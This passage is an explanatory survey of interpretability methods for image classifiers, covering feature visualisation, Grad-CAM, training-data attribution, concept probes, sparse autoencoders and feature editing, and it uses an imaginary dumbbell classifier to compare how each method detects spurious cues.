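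Hamblin and colleagues address this by hiding parts of the accentuated image with a mask based on an attribution map. Each attribution map is normally scaled by its own highest value, so even a photograph without the feature gets a bright spot somewhere. Hamblin and colleagues instead set the scale using many photographs. For example, the mask might hide regions that score below 2, fully show those above 10, and partly show those in between, so a region that scores 6 would be half visible. If nothing in the iguana photograph scores above 1 for "school bus", the mask hides the whole accentuation. The mask should prevent the mistake, but only if the attribution method is reliable, and many such methods did poorly at locating planted triggers in tests by Casper and colleagues.

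Another test suggests that the images depend on what the network has learned, as they must if they are to be used to check training. The researchers replaced the weights of more and more layers with random ones and accentuated a photograph of a junco, a small bird, towards several bird classes. With the trained network, the photograph changed towards the chosen bird. As the number of random layers grew, the changes went in seemingly random directions, until the penalty dominated and the photograph stayed as it was.

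### Whether accentuated images help people

Hamblin and colleagues also tested whether people who see accentuated images can predict a network better. They chose 50 units at random from a layer of InceptionV1. To find a case for each unit in which dataset examples might be misleading, they took a part of a photograph that activated the unit strongly but activated the rest of the layer very differently than the unit's top dataset example did. Optimisation should help most where the usual examples are unrepresentative, so this is close to the sharper test that the earlier comparisons lacked.

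Participants then chose which of two new image patches excited the unit more. Both patches produced activations about equally similar to those of the patch being explained, but one excited the unit and the other left it at zero. One group saw accentuated images, another saw the top dataset example for each unit, and a third saw no explanation. Each group had 97 or 98 people.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Reported standard error | Units for which it was best |
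|---|---|---|---|
| Accentuated image | 58.4% | 4.98 points | 22 |
| Dataset example | 55.9% | 5.04 points | 14 |
| None | 50.3% | 5.05 points | 17 |

The paper reports that accentuated images led to better predictions, with a p-value of 0.021, but doesn't specify the comparison. This claim follows a discussion of dataset examples, so it probably refers to the 2.5-point difference between the first two groups. The standard errors in the table don't support that p-value. A 2.5-point difference would have a standard error of about 7.1, which gives a p-value of about 0.7. Even the 8.1-point difference from the group with no explanation would give a p-value of about 0.25.

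The standard errors are probably too large. They match the formula for a single yes-or-no answer from each participant, which for 98 people and 58.4% correct gives √(0.584 × 0.416/98), or 4.98 percentage points. If each person answered all 50 questions, and the answers were independent, the difference of 2.5 points from dataset examples would have a standard error of about 1.0 and a p-value of about 0.01. This is close to the reported p-value, and the comparison with no explanation would give a far smaller one, so the reported p-value most likely refers to the comparison with dataset examples. But answers from one person, or about one unit, are not fully independent, so the evidence for an advantage may be weaker than this p-value implies.

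The benefit was small, whatever its exact significance. People who saw accentuated images still got about four in ten questions wrong, and for 17 units people did best with no explanation. The group with dataset examples also saw only one per unit. In the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, people did much better with nine strongly exciting photographs than with one, so a larger set might have eliminated the difference between the groups. And because no group saw ordinary feature visualisations, the experiment can't show whether the benefit came from the more natural activations.

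## How other methods answer the same question

An optimised picture shows what would raise a chosen activation. To check training, someone needs to know whether the network relies on something it shouldn't, and researchers have several other ways to find out. We can compare them using the imaginary dumbbell classifier because we know what is wrong with it. A dumbbell in the image adds 6 to the classifier's "dumbbell" logit and an arm adds 3, so the classifier misses some dumbbells that have no arm beside them and labels some arms as dumbbells when no dumbbell is present.

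| Method | What it could show about the dumbbell classifier | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset examples | Which photographs produce the highest "dumbbell" logit | A large collection of images, and the network's activations |
| Attribution map | Which parts of one photograph raised the logit | That photograph and, usually, gradients |
| Concept probe | Whether the logit rises as activations become more arm-like | Photographs with and without arms, activations and gradients |
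| Network dissection | Which units are active where an arm appears | Photographs with the arms outlined, and activation maps |
| Automatic captioning | A phrase that describes what excites a unit | Images, activations and a model that links images to words |
| Training-data attribution | Which training photographs led to a particular answer | The training images and their labels, and gradients for the weights |

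### Real photographs and heatmaps

Dataset examples are the simplest to produce. For the "dumbbell" logit, the top few photographs would have a logit of about 9 and show dumbbells in people's hands. If most photographs of dumbbells include an arm, these top photographs would look much the same for a network that ignored arms.

It helps to look further down the ranking. *Probing the Probes* mentions earlier advice to show images from several levels of activation, so that extreme ones don't dominate. The dumbbell classifier gives bare arms a logit of about 3, whereas a network that ignored arms would give them about 0. Someone who looked at photographs with logits near 3 might therefore notice the arms, if the collection included arms without dumbbells.

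Attribution maps show where the evidence lay in a single photograph. Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used methods, usually works on the last convolutional layer:

1. Run the photograph through the network and record each channel's activation map, A₁, A₂ and so on.
2. Compute the gradient of the class's logit with respect to every value in those maps.
3. Average the gradient over all positions in a channel to get that channel's weight, α.
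4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the results together and replace negative totals with zero.
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph and lay it on top as a heatmap.

In symbols, the heatmap is

L = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Suppose the layer has three channels and divides the photograph into quarters. The weights are 1 for a dumbbell channel, 0.5 for an arm channel and −1 for a channel that responds to bare floor.

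| Part of the photograph | Dumbbell channel | Arm channel | Floor channel | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 4 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The heatmap is strongest where the hand grips the dumbbell and weaker over the rest of the arm. This is a useful hint, but the bottom left quarter contains both a dumbbell and part of an arm, and the map can't separate them. Real maps are finer but still coarse. The last layer of ResNet50 has 7 by 7 positions for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so each position corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Attribution methods also had mixed results when researchers tested them on planted patches.

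A photograph of a dumbbell with no arm is harder to explain. The arm channel is zero everywhere, so it adds nothing to the heatmap. If the network gets this photograph wrong, the cause is the arm's missing 3 points, and the heatmap can't show that by highlighting any part of the photograph.

### Tracing a mistake to the training photographs

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, reproduced this problem with sheep and cows. They put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep, then trained a ResNet-18 to tell the two animals apart. The test images had no square, and the network often labelled the sheep in them as cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep.

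They then used training-data attribution, which looks for the training images that most influenced an answer. Their version compares two gradients:

S = cosine similarity of ∇E(test image) and ∇E(training image)

Here E is the network's error on an image, and ∇E lists how fast that error changes with each weight. If the gradients for a training image and a test image point in similar directions, a training step that lowers the error on the training image should also lower it on the test image. A negative score means the step should raise the error on the test image.

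A high score identifies an influential training image but not which part mattered. Bacha and George therefore calculated how the score changes with each pixel of the training image, which gives a heatmap of that image instead of the test image. For the mislabelled sheep, the most influential training images showed sheep with the red square, and the heatmap marked the square. When the researchers put the square in a larger share of the training images, the network recognised fewer sheep without it, and the heatmaps showed the square as more important.

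Bacha and George also tested the heatmaps on a collection of small photographs. They kept the 10% of pixels that a heatmap ranked highest, replaced the others with an average value, and trained the network on the result for one step. The error on the chosen test image fell by an average of 0.156, compared with 0.083 when they kept a random 10%. The advantage was no longer clear when they kept 70% of the pixels.

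If the network missed a dumbbell because there was no arm, the method might point to training photographs of people lifting dumbbells and mark their arms. Arms would probably be harder to find than the red square, though, because they vary in shape and position and their influence is spread over many photographs. The method also explains only one answer at a time, so it wouldn't reveal a fault that had not yet caused a mistake. A full search of ImageNet would mean comparing gradients for over a million training images.

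Influence functions, an older technique, estimate how the network would change if a training image counted slightly more. Bacha and George found their results less satisfactory, which fits earlier reports that influence functions tend to select unusual or mislabelled images.

### Testing for a concept chosen in advance

Someone who already suspects that the network associates arms with dumbbells can test this using its activations. They collect photographs with and without arms, record the activations in one layer, and train a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to separate the two groups. The probe's weights form a vector that should point from "no arm" towards "arm". TCAV then calculates how the score for "dumbbell" changes when the activations move slightly in that direction, and reports the share of photographs for which the score rises.

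In the dumbbell classifier, arms always add to the logit, so a perfect probe would give a share of 100%. The share would still be 100% if an arm added only 0.03 instead of 3, because it measures how often the score rises, not by how much. A network that relies heavily on arms could therefore get the same result as one that hardly uses them.

The probe may also have learned the wrong thing. *Probing the Probes* tests this on ResNet50 with 148 kinds of object, using 50 photographs that contain each object and 50 that don't. The probes were right 81% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then collected photographs that the first probe had wrongly identified as containing the object, and trained a second probe to distinguish them from other photographs without the object. None of the second probe's training photographs contained the object, yet it detected the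 object with an average accuracy of 74%.

The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. By comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Much of an ordinary probe's success may therefore come from an object's surroundings. A probe trained on photographs of arms in gyms could learn to detect dumbbells. A high TCAV score would then show only that the "dumbbell" logit rises when the network detects a dumbbell.

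The researchers compared several ways of exposing such probes. For "car", the dataset examples for the ordinary probe showed street scenes with roads and buildings, while those for a probe trained on car outlines showed shiny car parts. Optimised pictures similarly showed roads and vegetation for the ordinary probe and less background for the outline-trained probe. When the researchers removed the part of the ordinary probe's direction shared with the deliberately wrong probe, the road and vegetation became much less prominent in the optimised picture.

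Heatmaps of the regions each probe relied on showed that many probes for "building" used the upper corners of the photograph, perhaps to check for sky and so whether the scene was outdoors. The other visualisations did not make this obvious. TCAV scores were less useful for distinguishing the probes. For "dog", every kind of probe gave dog breeds a score of about 70%, and the scores for other classes rose and fell together. The researchers judged the pictures by eye and knew what each probe was meant to detect, but the comparison still suggests that optimised pictures often repeat what dataset examples show, while a heatmap can add information about position.

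Network dissection starts from a unit and compares the area where it is active with the outlines of many labelled concepts. One way to score the match is to divide the area they share by the total area they cover. If a unit is active at 100 positions, an arm covers 80, and they share 60, the score is 60/(100 + 80 − 60), or 0.5. This method can identify a unit that responds to arms without anyone suspecting arms first, but only if someone has included arms in the list and outlined them. It also doesn't show whether the "dumbbell" logit depends on the unit.

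Automatic captioning needs less labelling. A program can take the images that activate a unit, convert them to CLIP's numerical representation, and look for words with similar representations. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) warns that such methods depend on a fixed vocabulary and struggle with subtle concepts that CLIP doesn't capture. In the transformers studied, some features responded to vanishing points or to the narrow space between two objects. One early feature responded to an L-shaped corner only when it lined up with the transformer's grid of patches.

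A caption is also no better than the images it describes. If all the images that excite a unit show hands gripping dumbbells, the caption may be "dumbbell" even when the unit responds only to the hands. A developer who reads that caption beside the class "dumbbell" would probably see no reason to investigate.

### Combining pictures, heatmaps and human judgement

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, combined several of these methods to search for spurious cues on a larger scale. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because such networks produce clearer pictures, and examined 232 ImageNet classes. For each class, they chose five units from the layer before the logits by calculating

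(average activation on images the network assigns to the class) × (the unit's weight for the class)

which gives the unit's average contribution to the class's logit.

Five paid workers judged each of the 1,160 combinations of unit and class. They saw the five images that excited the unit most, a heatmap of each, and versions altered to excite the unit more. They decided whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 160 combinations were spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one spurious unit. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five units were spurious.

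When a heatmap highlights several things, an image altered to strengthen a unit's activation can show which of them the unit responds to. One heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it. Strengthening the unit's activation added wires to the image, which suggested that the unit responded to the wires and not the animal.

Singla and Feizi applied the labels to more photographs by taking, for each unit, the 65 training images of a class that activated it most. They showed another group of workers the five images with the strongest activation and the five with the weakest from each set of 65. For 152 of the 160 spurious units, most workers said that the heatmaps marked the same thing in both groups of five. The researchers could then use the heatmaps to mark cues in tens of thousands of images that nobody had labelled individually.

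They used these marked regions to test other networks. If m is a heatmap with values between 0 and 1, and z is random noise, the altered image is

x + σ(z × m)

so the noise is strongest where the heatmap is strongest. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the images of drakes before this change. Moderate noise (σ = 0.25) on spurious regions such as the water lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while the same noise on parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious unit, noise on some spurious region did at least 20 points more damage than noise on some part of the object.

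This test partly solves the problem that an adversarially trained network's clear pictures may not apply to an ordinary network. The cue comes from the adversarially trained network, and adding noise to that region shows whether the ordinary network is sensitive to it. However, the test would miss any cue that only the ordinary network uses. The noise also leaves the water visible, so the test measures the effect of disturbing the water. Photographs of drakes on grass would be a better test of what happens without water.

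The selection of units could also miss a cue. Singla and Feizi found more spurious units among those ranked fourth and fifth than among the top three, which suggests that they would have found others further down the list. Ranking units by their average contribution also favours common features over rare cues, as with the planted fork trigger. The method may not work for cues with no clear location in the image, such as a person's gender.

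### Why researchers look for features instead of units

Looking at more units won't help much if many of them are polysemantic. A network that needs to represent more things than it has units can give each thing its own combination of activations. Suppose a layer has two units and represents a dumbbell as (1, 0), an arm as (0, 1) and a pizza as roughly (0.7, 0.7). Both units respond to pizza, so the first unit's dataset examples would show dumbbells and pizzas, and the second unit's would show arms and pizzas.

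A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the three separate features. It learns to reconstruct the activations from its longer list of features while keeping most of that list at zero. One way to keep them at zero is to penalise the sum of the features' strengths. Given the activations (0.7, 0.7), the autoencoder could use pizza at strength 1, with a penalty of 1, or dumbbell and arm at 0.7 each, with a penalty of 1.4. The penalty therefore favours pizza. Another common design, TopK, sets everything but the k strongest features to zero.

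This preference for short descriptions can go wrong in exactly the cases that matter when checking a network's training. If every photograph of a dumbbell also shows an arm, and each has a strength of 1, separate features incur a penalty of 2 per photograph. A single feature for "dumbbell in a hand" would incur a penalty of only about 1.4, because the combined vector (1, 1) has a length of √2. The autoencoder may then learn the combined feature, whose picture would look like an ordinary photograph of someone lifting a weight. Training the autoencoder on a wider range of images could help, since images showing only an arm or only a dumbbell would favour separate features.

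*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* provides good evidence that the features are easier to interpret than units. People rated 640 displays per layer without knowing whether each showed a feature or a unit. Both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field found the features easier to interpret throughout the network, though features in the middle layers were harder to understand than those in the early and late layers. The displays used real images with the most strongly activating patch marked, rather than optimised pictures.

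Features also gave a more compact account than units of how a network reaches an answer. The researchers kept only the features that seemed most important for an image's class, replaced the others with their typical values, and measured how much of the class's score remained. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, 94.1% remained, averaged over different numbers of features, compared with 61.4% when they kept units instead. They also found curve features that the transformer built from line features, much as InceptionV1 does, although the two networks have very different designs.

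### Changing the network to see what matters

Switching off an arm feature measures how much it affects the network's answers, which even a clear picture of the feature can't show. If we remove the arm's contribution from the dumbbell classifier, the dumbbell logit for a bare arm falls from 3 to 0, and the network no longer labels any of the 200 photographs of arms as dumbbells. But the logit for photographs of a dumbbell with an arm also falls, from 9 to 6, and the share that the network recognises drops from 95% to 60%. Removing a harmful feature can therefore make ordinary accuracy much worse if the network hasn't learned enough about the object itself.

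*SALVE* combines pictures and edits in this way. Its main experiment used a ResNet-18 adapted to ten image classes. A sparse autoencoder learned features from the network's last layer before the logits. Activation maximisation for one feature turned random noise first into circles and then into objects with the dimpled surface of a golf ball. Heatmaps showed where individual features appeared in a photograph. In one photograph of a golf ball, different features corresponded to the whole ball, its surface and parts of the club.

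Once a feature has been identified, the method permanently changes the weights that lead to the logits:

new weight = old weight × max(0, 1 − α|c|)

Here c is how much the feature contributes to a unit, and α is the strength of the edit. Changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens the feature. Suppose one unit supplies the 6 points for a dumbbell and another supplies the 3 for an arm, and c for the arm feature is 0.1 for the first unit and 0.8 for the second. An edit with α = 1.25 multiplies the first unit's weight by 0.875 and the second's by 0. This removes the arm's 3 points but also lowers the dumbbell's from 6 to 5.25, because the arm feature contributes slightly to the dumbbell unit.

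Such side effects were small in the experiments. One photograph contained both a church and a golf ball, and the network classified it as a church. Weakening the church feature or strengthening the golf-ball feature changed the classification to "golf ball". On the test set, weakening the church feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on other classes. Two other editing methods, which did not use this kind of weight change, did about as well.

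One feature, shared by churches and petrol pumps, responded to towers and tower-like shapes. When the researcher weakened it, accuracy fell on petrol pumps, hardly changed on churches and rose slightly on chainsaws. A picture of a tower could not have shown these differences. They suggest that the network relied on the shape to recognise some older, column-shaped pumps, had other evidence for churches, and treated a tower as evidence against a chainsaw.

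*SALVE* also estimates how strong an edit must be to reduce a class's logit to zero (leaving out the constant bₖ). A class that needs only a weak edit relies more on the feature. In a vision transformer, accuracy fell to half well before the typical logit reached zero, because an image is misclassified as soon as another class's logit exceeds the correct one's. The change in the network's answers is therefore more useful for checking training. With 100 classes instead of ten, classes shared features more often, and edits affected other classes more.

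**Removing a known spurious cue.** The residual replacement model, the method the 2025 transformer study is named after, connects sparse-autoencoder features across layers. It starts with the last-layer features that most affect a class's logit, then works backwards to the features that most affect those. For an image labelled "freight car", it connected the freight-car feature to three earlier features, which responded to containers, wheels and graffiti.

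The researchers examined seven ImageNet classes for which Neuhaus and colleagues had already found spurious cues. For each class, they inspected one image containing the cue, identified the feature that represented the cue and switched that feature off. They then measured how well the class's score separated real examples of the class from images that showed only the cue, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

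| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Separation of the class from its cue |
|---|---|---|
| Original vision transformer | 84.9% | 0.854 |
| With the spurious features switched off | 84.8% | 0.904 |
| With an earlier correction by Neuhaus and colleagues | 84.8% | 0.917 |

Before the edit, a random image of the cue alone scored higher than a random image of the class about 14.6% of the time. The edit reduced this to about 9.6%, preventing roughly a third of these errors. This large improvement required inspecting only one image per class, and it comes close to that of the earlier correction, which analyses all the training images of a class.

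The small fall in overall accuracy is harder to interpret. Only 350 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images belong to these seven classes. If the researchers made all seven edits at once and measured accuracy on the full set, a fall of 0.1 percentage points would mean about 50 fewer correct classifications. All 50 could be in the seven edited classes, lowering accuracy on those classes by about 14 points. Accuracy for each edited class would show whether the network could still recognise freight cars without relying on graffiti.

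**Searching for an unknown cue.** People knew what to look for in those seven classes. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, September 2026) proposes a search that doesn't require a suspicion or a person's judgement about which features are spurious. It uses a cross-layer transcoder instead of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. This second network learns sparse features that reproduce part of the original network's calculations, and its weights show how strongly a feature in one layer can affect features in later layers. The resulting map of connections is called a concept circuit.

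Chen and colleagues multiplied the strength of each connection by how often its two features are active together, because strength alone can be misleading when that is rare. To test the resulting map, they took the ten concepts most strongly connected to a class and set each to its average value. For CLIP, this lowered accuracy over 50 random classes from 60% to 22%, while replacing random concepts did not lower it. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 70% to 44%, compared with 66% for random concepts.

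To find spurious cues, the program takes the feature that most affects a class's logit and looks for earlier features that are strongly connected to it but seldom active in photographs of the class. In the ImageNet-trained transformer, the search identified graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Both match the findings of Neuhaus and colleagues, which is encouraging, but two successes on known cues don't show how many false alarms the search produces.

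The rule would also have trouble with the dumbbell. Chen and colleagues treat a feature as causal if it is strongly connected to the class and often active in photographs of it. Bird feeders appear in a minority of hummingbird photographs, so the rule can classify them as non-causal. But if arms appear in 90% of dumbbell photographs, the rule would classify them as causal. The researchers combined photographs from three collections to reduce this kind of bias, but that won't help if people tend to photograph dumbbells in use. The rule could also classify a genuine part of an object as non-causal if that part is seldom visible.

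"Without human inspection" therefore applies to how the program selects suspicious features. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits do not fully capture cause and effect, and that a person still has to interpret the features. For example, someone has to look at the example images to discover that a feature represents graffiti, and then decide whether the network should rely on graffiti to recognise a freight car.

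They also tested whether removing features could correct a classifier built on CLIP and trained on Waterbirds, the dataset with misleading backgrounds. They kept the features that were active for both water and land backgrounds and replaced the rest with their averages. SpLiCE, one of the methods in the comparison, describes CLIP's representation of an image in words, and a person then removes words such as "forest" and "bamboo".

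| Features removed | Accuracy on landbirds over land | Accuracy on waterbirds over land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 48% |
| Random active features | 100% | 22% |
| Chosen with a sparse autoencoder | 99% | 53% |
| Chosen by hand with SpLiCE | 97% | 60% |
| Chosen with concept circuits | 95% | 71% |

The random removals serve as a control, showing that disturbing the network doesn't in itself help it recognise waterbirds over land. They made the network answer "landbird" more often, which raised its accuracy on landbirds and lowered it on waterbirds. The gain from concept circuits is substantial, but this part of the method started from training images sorted by background, so someone already had to know that the background was the problem. The comparison also leaves out birds over water, so it doesn't show whether the change made the network worse at recognising landbirds there.

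### Which methods are worth using together

Dataset examples and optimised pictures of the same unit overlap the most in what they show. They usually led to the same interpretation of a concept probe, and people who saw both kinds of image predicted a unit's behaviour no better than people who saw one. Captions based on dataset examples save time but add no independent evidence. If the examples always show a dumbbell with an arm, the caption will also leave it unclear whether the unit responds to the dumbbell, the arm or both. Images with weaker activations, or photographs that show the dumbbell and the arm separately, would be more useful.

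Heatmaps and optimised pictures complement each other, because a heatmap can show where a feature is and an optimised picture can show what it might be. Grad-CAM and training-data attribution also work well together for explaining mistakes. Grad-CAM can highlight a misleading object in the test image, while training-data attribution can reveal a cue whose absence caused the error. Network dissection and concept probes are most useful when there is a reliable list of things to test for.

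Switching a feature off adds to all of these methods by showing how much the feature matters to the network, but interpreting the result still depends on having identified the feature correctly. In the dumbbell classifier, switching off the true arm feature lowers recognition of held dumbbells by 35 percentage points, the same as the difference between photographs with and without arms in the four-set test. If switching off a supposed arm feature lowered recognition by 35 points, but recognition was only 5 points lower on otherwise similar photographs without arms, the feature would matter to the network but would probably represent more than an arm.
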